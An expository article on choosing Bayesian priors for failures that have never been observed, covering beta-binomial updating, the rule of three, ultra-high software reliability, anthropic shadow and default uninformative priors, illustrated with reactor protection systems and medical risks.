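# Choosing a prior for failures that have never happened, and knowing when to elicit a new one

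## What is a prior, and what does it mean to update or re-elicit one?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a person's probability distribution for an unknown quantity before they take a given set of data into account. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, called the posterior. People who start from quite different priors usually reach similar posteriors when data are plentiful, but often do not when data are scarce. Data tend to be scarcest for severe failures, which may never have happened at all in a well-built system.

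Suppose that the protection system of a nuclear reactor has responded correctly to 1,000 demands. A demand, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) use the term in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, is a set of circumstances in which the system must shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state. Dividing failures by demands gives zero, but hardly anyone would accept that as the probability of failure on demand 1,001. The record counts in the system's favour, but estimating that probability also requires a view of how reliable the system was likely to be before the 1,000 demands, which is called the prior.

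Littlewood and Wright took their example from discussions about the software-based protection system of a real reactor, which had a design target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The utility company owned a simulator, and the parties agreed that it could produce demands statistically representative of real operation. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, simulated demands in a similar way for a digital control system at a test reactor in Idaho. They took accident sequences from the reactor's risk assessment, simulated the pressures, temperatures and flows that would follow, fed the resulting signals to the control system and checked whether it produced a shutdown signal. Representative demands matter because a failure probability means little without them. The same equipment could fail once in 10,000 demands at one plant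 and once in 100 at another where the demands are harder.

### Chance, and uncertainty about the chance

The failure probability, p, is the unknown chance that a system fails on one demand, or in one unit of operation. Two kinds of uncertainty surround it. *Types of uncertainty*, a guide on a University of Dundee website, uses the standard names: aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The guide's example of aleatory uncertainty is a fair roulette wheel. Even a gambler who knows everything about the wheel cannot say where the ball will land. If the wheel may be bent, the gambler is also unsure what the chances are, and recording a few thousand spins would reduce this epistemic uncertainty.

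In the reactor case, p describes the chance in the world. If the protection system runs on software, much of that chance comes from which demand arrives next, since a program may handle nearly every combination of sensor readings correctly and fail on a few. The prior describes the analyst's uncertainty about p. It is a distribution over the possible values of p, and it gives more weight to the values the analyst thinks are more credible.

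The link between p and the record is the likelihood: the probability of the observed data for each possible value of p. Littlewood and Wright assume that every demand carries the same p and that the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. They call this independence an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a reactor, where demands are likely to come far apart in time. Under that assumption the probability of a failure-free record, a run of n demands without the failure of interest, is

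(1 − p)^n

For n = 1,000, the probability of seeing no failures is about 0.00004 if p is 1 in 100, 0.37 if p is 1 in 1,000, 0.90 if p is 1 in 10,000, and 0.99 if p is 1 in 100,000. So the record is very hard to reconcile with a failure probability of 1 in 100, but it barely helps anyone choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and any preference between those two has to come from elsewhere.

### The beta-binomial rule

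Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, value by value, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. For a general prior this takes a computer. For the beta family of distributions it takes only addition, which is the main reason why analysts use the family so often. A Beta(a, b) distribution, with a and b both greater than zero, has a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

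and a mean of a/(a + b). If the system fails r times in n demands, the likelihood is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents:

p^(a+r−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−r−1)

This is again a beta density, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + r, b + n − r) posterior after r failures in n trials. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here.

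The mean of the posterior is (a + r)/(a + b + n), and with no failures it reduces to

a/(a + b + n)

This number is also the probability of failure on the next demand, because that probability is the average of p over the analyst's current distribution for p. For a system that runs continuously, the corresponding update uses a gamma prior over the number of failures per hour. After r failures in t hours, Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + r, b + t), with mean (a + r)/(b + t).

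In the formula, a and b enter the posterior exactly as real observations do, so a Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to imagined earlier data with a failures in a + b demands. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical case in these terms. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients to receive a new agent have no such reaction. Winkler et al. set the prior mean to the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, and suppose a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that figure. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgments.

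This prior is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 imagined patients, which shows how much weight it carries against the data. The data cover 167 real patients, many more than 28, so they move the estimate a long way, from 0.15% to 0.022%. In general, n trials without a failure multiply the mean by (a + b)/(a + b + n), so the larger a + b is, the less the same data change the estimate.

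Sometimes the analyst has real earlier experience but discounts it. In *Bayesian Reliability*, Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) give an example, with invented data, of a bomb that has failed 3 of 17 earlier tests. Those tests were only partly realistic, so Wilson and Fronczyk count them as 7 tests when they build the prior for the next round.

### The same record with different priors

Two engineers judge the same 1,000 demands. One is doubtful about the protection system and starts from Beta(1, 99), equivalent to one failure in 100 demands. The other is confident and starts from Beta(1, 9,999), equivalent to one failure in 10,000. Both accept the record and apply the rule correctly, but their final estimates differ by a factor of ten. The table also includes a third engineer, labelled "divided", whose prior has the same mean as the doubtful engineer's but a different shape.

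| Engineer | Prior | Mean of p before the record | Posterior | Chance of failure on demand 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | Beta(1, 99) | 1 in 100 | Beta(1, 1,099) | 1 in 1,100 |
| Confident | Beta(1, 9,999) | 1 in 10,000 | Beta(1, 10,999) | 1 in 11,000 |
| Divided | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1 in 100 | Beta(0.1, 1,009.9) | 1 in 10,100 |

The record has brought the doubtful and the confident engineer's estimates closer together. They started a factor of 100 apart, and nearly all of the movement was in the doubtful engineer's estimate. The confident engineer's prior was already equivalent to 10,000 demands, so another 1,000 lower that estimate by only about a tenth.

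Before the test, the divided engineer and the doubtful one would both have said 1 in 100 if asked for a single estimate of p. But the divided engineer puts about half of the prior probability on values below 1 in 10,000, balanced by a small probability of values far above 1 in 100. The doubtful engineer gives values below 1 in 10,000 a probability of only about 1%. A system with a high p would almost certainly have failed at least once in 1,000 demands, so the clean record nearly rules out the high values and leaves the divided engineer with mostly very small ones. The prior mean therefore doesn't determine the answer on its own, and an analyst also has to specify how the probability is spread around it.

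The spread matters again when the question covers more than the next demand. Littlewood and Wright point out that people really want to know whether the system will function adequately over its life, for example through all the demands expected in a year. Averaging over the doubtful engineer's whole posterior gives about a 52% probability of another 1,000 demands without a failure. Fixing p at the posterior mean, 1 in 1,100, gives about 40%. The results differ because all the demands share one unknown p, so a long run without failures is likely if p is low, while a high p tends to produce several failures. Replacing the distribution with its mean ignores this effect and loses the distinction between chance and ignorance about p.

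None of this determines which prior the engineers should hold. Textbooks offer ready-made priors, such as Beta(1, 1), which spreads the probability evenly between zero and one, but someone still has to decide whether an even spread describes what is known about a reactor protection system.

### Eliciting a prior, updating it, and eliciting a new one

The usual way to obtain an informed prior is elicitation, a structured procedure that turns the knowledge of people who know the system into a probability distribution. O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), stresses that simply asking experts what they think is not enough, because naive questions produce predictable biases in the answers. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, separate three roles: an expert knows the subject, a facilitator draws out that knowledge, and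 an analyst forms the distribution, though one person may fill more than one role. For the contrast-agent prior, two judgments were enough to fix both a and b, namely a mean and a value that the risk would exceed only one time in twenty.

Updating a prior means using Bayes' theorem to revise it in light of new information, while keeping the same model and set of possibilities. Re-eliciting a prior means setting the old one aside and building a new one from what is now known about the system.

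A failure by itself requires only an ordinary update, but changing the system afterwards may justify eliciting a new prior. If the protection system fails on demand 1,001, the doubtful engineer's posterior becomes Beta(2, 1,099), and the chance of failure on the next demand doubles to about 1 in 550. Falconer and colleagues describe a company that elicits a prior for the failure of its new security system. A breach would supply one observation, and the posterior would probably differ only slightly from the prior. But the company would also be likely to change the system after a breach, and the experts' judgments were about the system before the change. New priors may then suit the changed system better than the old posterior. Littlewood and Wright, however, carry the posterior across a software repair, so that the failure still counts against the repaired version.

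A redesigned component illustrates the difference. Suppose an electromechanical relay has operated 1,000 times without failing. Its maker's engineers began with a prior of Beta(1, 99) and have updated it to Beta(1, 1,099). The maker then replaces the relay with a solid-state one, which does the same job with no moving parts. The new relay operates 50 times without failing.

Updating adds the 50 operations to the existing distribution and gives Beta(1, 1,149), or a 1 in 1,150 chance of failure on the next operation. To re-elicit, the maker asks its engineers what they expect of the new relay, given its circuit, its sensitivity to heat and voltage surges, and whatever they know of similar devices. Suppose they settle on Beta(1, 199). Adding the 50 operations gives Beta(1, 249), or a 1 in 250 chance of failure.

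Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the first assumes that the solid-state relay has the same p as the electromechanical one. It therefore gives 1,000 operations of a mechanism with moving contacts the same weight as operations of a device that has none. Engineers who re-elicit can still use those operations as evidence about a related device, and decide how much weight to give them.

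## How much can a record without failures teach?

The 1,000 failure-free demands on the reactor protection system almost ruled out high failure probabilities but did little to distinguish between low ones. Failure-free records of any length have this pattern. When p is small, the likelihood (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), which depends only on np, the expected number of failures in n demands. A clean record is very unlikely when np is well above 1, but nearly every system with np well below 1 would produce one, whether it was good or superb.

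| Failure probability, p | Chance of no failure in 1,000 demands | Chance of no failure in 30,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds between two failure probabilities by the ratio between their rows. A thousand clean demands multiply the odds of 10⁻⁴ against 10⁻² by about 21,000, but those of 10⁻⁶ against 10⁻⁴ by only 1.1. An engineer who thought 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ equally likely before the test would give 10⁻⁶ a probability of 52% after it. With 30,000 clean demands, that probability would be 95%, but the odds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ would still barely change.

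### The rule of three

A common way to summarise a clean record is to ask how high p could be before the record became surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%, the calculation is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n trials without the event, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. For the 1,000 reactor demands, the bound is 3 in 1,000. For the 167 patients who received the new contrast agent, it is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, so their results could not have shown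 that the new agent was as safe.

Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk", which is too strong, because a system with a higher p can still pass the tests by luck. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the classical statement means software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The rule does not give a 95% probability that p lies below the bound, because a probability about p requires a prior.

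Suppose that 99 of every 100 systems from a supplier have a p of 1 in 100, and the other one is almost perfect. A buyer tests each system on 300 demands, and completing them without a failure gives 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100. About five of the 99 poor systems pass by luck, along with the good one. So about 83% of the systems that pass are poor, even though the test gives 95% confidence in each of them.

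The bound is also a bad estimate of p, and using it as an estimate in a later calculation can make the final answer less cautious. Drug regulators come close to doing this. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that their guidance applies the rule to some side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can put those effects in too high a frequency category. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as an estimate instead. They imagine a hospital that changes its treatment of sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients, where the national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, and their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a reduction in risk. The 50 patients are weak evidence of a reduction, because at the old rate of 1 in 100 a hospital would see no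 preventable deaths in 50 cases about 60% of the time.

### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to meet targets far below anything in the table. The best-known target, for civil airliners, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. It formally excludes software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider unreasonable. They also defend setting the target this low, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

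If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/t, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The fleet would not fly that many hours. A 10% chance of a failure in 30 years at 10⁻⁹ per hour implies about 10⁸ hours of flying, and 10⁸ hours without a failure would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is thirty times too high.

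Running many copies at once shortens the test, but it still takes too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ failure probability for a ten-hour mission. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait to about 114 years, but Butler and Finelli think cost will rarely allow more than ten copies.

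Littlewood and Strigini also examine two hoped-for shortcuts. One is the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement seen as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If that trend continued indefinitely, the program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. They explain that testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the rarer ones that remain take ever longer to find. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

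The other short cut is to test faster than real time, which can work for a system that rarely receives inputs. If it gets one a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run faster than real time. A reactor protection system is much closer to the first kind, and its reliability targets are also far looser. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and a simulator might well provide them.

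Littlewood and Strigini argue in Bayesian terms that an observer who starts with a particular flat prior on the failure rate, and then sees t hours of operation without failure, should expect a 50:50 chance of another t hours without failure. Even odds of lasting 10⁹ hours would thus take 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation. A stronger prior shortens the test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. In their example, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for 10⁶ hours without failure, but can test it for only 10³. One gamma prior that gives those odds after a failure-free test already gives the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds four percentage points.

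Their conclusion that the observer must have believed in the system from the start is slightly too strong, because the 46% depends on their choice of gamma prior. By conditional probability alone, someone who ends at 50% must have started at half the probability they gave to the system surviving the test. If they thought the system had an even chance of failing during the first 1,000 hours, they could have started at 25%. But hardly anyone submits a safety-critical system for approval while thinking that. If they were nearly certain it would survive the test, they must have started close to 50%.

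### How the formula can fail

All this arithmetic assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, that the trials resemble future service, and that someone would have noticed every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, a clean record is usually weaker evidence than it looks.

Software failures may come in clusters, because a run of similar inputs can pass through the same faulty region of a program. Salako and Zhao represent this with a model in which λ now stands for the probability that one failure follows another. The likelihood of a clean record becomes

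(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1)

When λ equals p, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. When λ is 1, it is 1 − p for any n, because the system fails either on every demand or on none, so demands after the first add no information. If p is 1 in 100 and λ is 0.9, failures arrive in runs of ten on average. The chance of 1,000 clean demands is then 0.36, compared with 0.00004 under independence, so the clean record provides about as much evidence as 100 independent clean demands.

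*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that doubts about whether tests are independent change almost nothing in some assessments but have an effect too large to ignore in others. In some cases, a record with no failures even gives less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

Representative conditions are hard to secure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. They describe a program that stops doing its critical job when a certain combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. Logs of normal operation don't contain that combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see occasional failures, even if every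 other input matches the logs. In another of their cases, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Failure-free operation with GPS available could not have revealed that dependence, however long it lasted.

The third assumption is that the people keeping the record notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If observers notice a known fraction d of failures, the likelihood of a clean record is (1 − dp)^n and the bound rises to 3/(dn). If they catch one failure in ten, 1,000 clean demands support a bound of 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 1,000. Usually nobody knows d, so Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, even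 of failures that another fault has masked.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A catastrophe that kills everyone who might have recorded it looks like an extreme case of an unnoticed failure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such events bias the historical record, so that people who rely on it underestimate the danger. Their example is a supervolcanic eruption. Let P be the probability that one occurs in a given period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people at the end of the period, the proportion with an eruption is

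PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1 in 11, so survivors would tend to find 5.5 times fewer eruptions in their past than the true chance implies. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply the argument to hazards whose frequency people judge mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from elsewhere, such as a survey of nearby stars, can avoid the bias.

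Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 1 in 11 but denies that anyone should correct for it. Suppose that there have been k eruptions in n periods, and that life came through them all. The likelihood of that history is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The factor Q^k is the probability of surviving the eruptions that did occur. It doesn't contain P, so it doesn't change the relative likelihood of different values of P, and the estimate is the same as it would be for a coin. For any given P, survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than P would predict, but survival is also evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel. Thomas attributes the factor of 5.5 to counting the first effect and neglecting the second. He also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's history from the safety of her own planet. Her existence never depended on the eruptions,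 so she has no selection effect to correct for, and an Earthling with the same evidence about them should reach the same estimate.

The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence. If every eruption is fatal, the likelihood of n quiet periods is (1 − P)^n, the same as for any failure-free record. For anyone who takes survival as given before looking at the record, the likelihood is 1 for every value of P, so the record provides no information about P. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, tests this second view with a game of Russian roulette involving two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random and, after surviving the first round, can keep it or switch for the second. Players who plan to keep it have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about a 1 in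 1,000 chance. If survival carried no information, the player would have no reason to prefer keeping the same gun.

The post does find that the shadow could survive if there were a great many inhabited planets and people reasoned as if they were a random draw from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. It treats that choice of observers as arbitrary. Thomas also concedes that the analysis depends on contested views about when a person's beliefs should match known chances. Still, the cancellation is hard to dispute in the simple model that Ćirković and colleagues used, and anyone who wants to apply the correction now has to justify it.

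The size of the effect is also in dispute. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, which still leaves millions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, base their estimate on when the Earth formed rather than on its survival. If events that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such events happen at most once per billion years on average. According to Thomas, at 95% confidence their method puts the average interval between events at 2.5 billion years or more, while simply counting survival as evidence gives a minimum of 4.5 billion, less than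 twice as long.

If survival does count, *Homo sapiens* has a failure-free record of about 200,000 years, and the rule of three bounds the yearly risk of extinction at about 1.5 in 100,000. That bound covers only hazards whose rate has been steady throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. For a hazard that appeared in the last century, the record is at most 100 years long, and the bound is no lower than 3% a year.

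## Can a standard uninformative prior settle the question?

An uninformative prior is a ready-made distribution meant to add as little as possible to the data. Statisticians have proposed several, and for a record without failures their results differ by a factor of three or more. None is clearly right, so the doubtful and the confident engineer can't settle their disagreement simply by adopting a standard prior and updating it on the 1,000 failure-free demands.

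### Four default priors

The oldest standard uninformative prior is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which spreads probability evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the 1770s. Under this prior, after r failures in n trials, the next trial's chance of failing is (r + 1)/(n + 2), as if the analyst had seen one extra failure and one extra success. This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, reduces to 1/(n + 2) when there have been no failures.

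A prior that is uniform on one scale is generally not uniform on another. The uniform prior on a failure probability p puts 90% of its weight on values above 1 in 10 and only 0.01% on values below 1 in 10,000, so an analyst who thinks in powers of ten would probably not consider it neutral. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that leads to the same prior whichever scale the analyst starts from. For a failure probability, the rule gives Beta(½, ½). Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, explains this prior as uniform over arcsin √p, the scale on which estimates from a large sample are about equally precise at every value.

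Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), corresponds to no imagined trials. If the record contains both failures and successes, the posterior mean equals the observed frequency. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓) instead, because it puts the posterior median very close to the observed frequency. After one failure in 40 trials, this prior gives a 51% probability that the true failure rate is above 1 in 40. The uniform prior gives 73%, Jeffreys' 57% and Haldane's 37%.

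For the reactor protection system's 1,000 clean demands, the four priors lead to these results:

| Prior | Chance of failure on demand 1,001 | 95% upper bound on p | Probability that p is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 1,002 | 3.0 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 in 2,002 | 1.9 in 1,000 | 35% |
| Neutral, Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 1 in 3,002 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 51% |
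| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none |

A Beta(a, a) prior has a posterior mean of a/(n + 2a) after n demands without a failure. More testing therefore lowers the estimates but doesn't bring them proportionally closer. After a million failure-free demands, the uniform prior's estimate is still three times the neutral prior's. Ten failures in 1,000 demands would bring all four estimates within 10% of one another.

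Haldane's prior gives no answer because its posterior is improper, meaning that the total probability is infinite. After n clean trials, the density is proportional to

p^(−1) × (1 − p)^(n−1)

Close to zero, this density is practically 1/p. The area under 1/p between a tiny value ε and some fixed value c is ln(c/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no rescaling can make the total area equal one. A longer clean record doesn't help, because it changes only the second factor, which is close to 1 when p is tiny. A single failure would help, because it multiplies the density by p, cancelling the 1/p.

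Replacing the zeros with very small numbers only hides the problem. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), one clean demand would make an analyst about 99% sure that p is below one in a million. Kerman regards such conclusions as excessively informative, but acknowledges that the argument for the neutral prior also fails on a clean record. The observed frequency is then zero and the whole posterior lies above it, so no prior of this type can put the posterior median at zero.

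In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) find that only two of the common uninformative priors, the uniform and one due to Zellner, agree with the rule of three. They favour the uniform. Anyone who wants Bayesian and classical bounds to match has a reason to choose the uniform too.

### A default for things that may never fail

All the priors in the table give zero probability to the system never failing. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the discomfort this has caused. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, calculated that if 100 instances have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the rest all doing the same. He thought people had good reason to be more confident that the pattern would continue, because they also know that nature tends to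 follow uniform laws. Jeffreys objected that Laplace's result "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

In 1932 Haldane suggested a different prior from the one that bears his name. It puts a probability of ½ on "never fails" and spreads the other ½ uniformly over p. If the system never fails, a clean record is certain. If p is uniform, n clean trials have a probability of 1/(n + 1). The record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "never fails" by n + 1, and its probability rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2). A failure on the next trial requires that "never fails" is false, which has a probability of 1/(n + 2), and then that the trial fails, which has a probability of 1/(n + 2) again:

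1/(n + 2)²

After 1,000 clean demands this is about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the figure from Laplace's rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from the ½. If the analyst gives "never fails" a prior probability of P, the formula becomes

(1 − P)/((n + 2)(nP + 1))

With P at 10%, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 112,000, and with P at 1% it is about 1 in 11,000. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the approach with Goldbach's conjecture, which either holds for every even number above 2 or doesn't. A prior probability of ½ seems harmless there, partly because computers have checked so many cases. For a safety system, it would mean assuming before any test that the system has a 50% chance of being perfect, and an engineer would have to justify that assumption.

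### Years or decades

Laplace's rule requires a count of trials. Reactor demands supply one, but an earthquake zone or a continuously running pump does not. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One of them treats the decade as a single clean trial. The rule then gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, or 33%. The other counts ten clean years and multiplies the chances of ten more:

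11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

That leaves a 10/21 chance of an earthquake, or 48%. If we divide the decade into N equal periods, the chance of another quiet decade is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the periods get shorter.

Both seismologists used the same record, but they started from different priors. Before any data come in, a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade gives a decade without one a probability of 1 in 2, while a uniform prior on the chance per year gives it a probability of 1 in 11. Neither seismologist chose these probabilities, which followed from the unit of time each prior used.

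Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit of time by looking for a prior density f(λ) for the rate of events, λ, that keeps its form when the unit changes. If the change of unit turns λ into cμ, the density for μ is c × f(cμ). This equals f(μ) for every c only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, relates this prior to Haldane's through the same kind of invariance argument, which leads to 1/λ for a rate and to Beta(0, 0) for a probability. Like Haldane's prior, the 1/λ prior has no proper posterior when there are no events in the record.

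Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to add one imagined event. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is then

1/(1 + t/T)

After ten years without a failure, the formula gives a 50% chance of another ten without one, whatever unit of time is used. Applying Laplace's rule to ever shorter periods leads to the same formula. It also matches Littlewood and Strigini's result that a system which has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

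The formula no longer depends on the unit, but assuming one imagined event is still a choice. The Jeffreys prior for a rate is equivalent to half an event in zero time, and Kerman's to a third of an event. Neither depends on the unit, yet they put the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 29% and 21% instead of 50%. The formula also gives badly wrong answers for new systems. It would put the chance that a dam that has stood for one week fails within ten years at 99.8%. Sevilla and Erdil themselves advise against using it when the forecast covers far more time than the record, or when there are good reasons to expect the first event to take a long time.

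Two other proposals require the analyst to know something about the subject, which an uninformative prior was supposed to make unnecessary. Tom Davidson sets the probability of an event in the first year from a reference class, a group of comparable past cases, and keeps the one imagined event. Jonas Moss chooses a natural unit for the problem, sets the uniform prior in that unit and converts it to whatever other unit is needed.

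The dispute matters much less once events have occurred. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of another large earthquake in Chile before 2030. Using the three most recent earthquakes, their approach gives 62% and Laplace's rule, counting by months, gives 76%. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, their approach gives 56% and Laplace's rule, counting by years, gives about 60%.

### Fixing the mean and little else

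Nuclear risk analysts had trouble with default priors when they combined many small records. Atwood studied a standby system that injects water into the reactor vessel of a boiling water reactor. It could fail in six ways, including a valve that stayed shut and a pump that started but didn't keep running. Atwood estimated the probability of each failure with the Jeffreys prior and combined them. The pooled data from seven years gave a 5.8% chance that the system would fail when needed. When the customer then asked for a figure for each year, all seven were higher than the pooled one.

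Atwood called this a "Lake Wobegon effect", after the fictional town where all the children are above average, though here every year was worse than average. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of ½, and a short record leaves the estimate close to it. In 1993 the valve faced only two demands and opened both times, but its estimated chance of failing on the next demand under the Jeffreys prior is still 17%. Combining several such estimates makes a good system look poor. Atwood thought it "ridiculous" to start by assuming that safety equipment is out of service half the time.

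The constrained noninformative prior was Atwood's solution. The analyst supplies a mean, m, and the prior is otherwise as close as possible to an even spread on the arcsine scale. "As close as possible" means having the greatest entropy, a standard measure of how flat a distribution is. The density is proportional to

e^(cp) × p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

where c is whatever number produces the required mean. For small m, the result is nearly the same as Beta(½, 1/(2m)), or half a failure in 1/(2m) imagined demands.

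After the 1,000 reactor demands without a failure, this prior gives a chance of failure of about 1 in 3,000 if its mean is 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 12,000 if its mean is 1 in 10,000. These estimates are more believable than ones pulled towards ½, but someone has to supply the mean, and a tenfold disagreement about it still leaves a fourfold disagreement after the test.

This prior also responds less to data than its name suggests. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, apply it to a motor-driven pump with an assumed mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the pump failed on 25 of 50 demands, the new estimate would be only about 5%, while the Jeffreys prior would give 50%. The constrained prior has a light tail, so it gives almost no probability to high values of p. Its 99.9th percentile is only about 1 in 100.

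Kelly and colleagues compare it with priors that have heavier tails. One of these still moderates the estimate after zero or one failure in 50 demands, but its influence drops sharply at two failures, and from then on the data dominate. Another is a mixture, with a 99% probability that the pump is in good condition and a 1% probability that it is degraded and fails about ten times as often as the overall average. A mixture like this can respond sensibly to early failures, but it has five parameters, and Kelly and colleagues consider the work of setting them a serious practical drawback. The choice of prior matters even while the record is clean, because it affects how quickly the first failures will change the estimate.

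### Conservative or candid?

Winkler and colleagues argue that when an event has never occurred, analysts should stop looking for an uninformative prior and use what they know. None of the 167 patients given the new contrast agent had a serious reaction. When Winkler and colleagues apply Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1 to this result, the 95% upper bound on the risk ranges from practically zero to 1.8%, depending on a. With only ten patients, it could be as high as 24%. They conclude that an analysis that depends this much on the choice of default prior cannot count as objective.

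Every one of these priors also puts half its probability on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the uniform prior gives the next patient a 0.59% risk, the Jeffreys prior 0.30% and the neutral prior 0.20%. All three are above the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, so the new agent would be judged riskier than the old one despite having caused no reactions.

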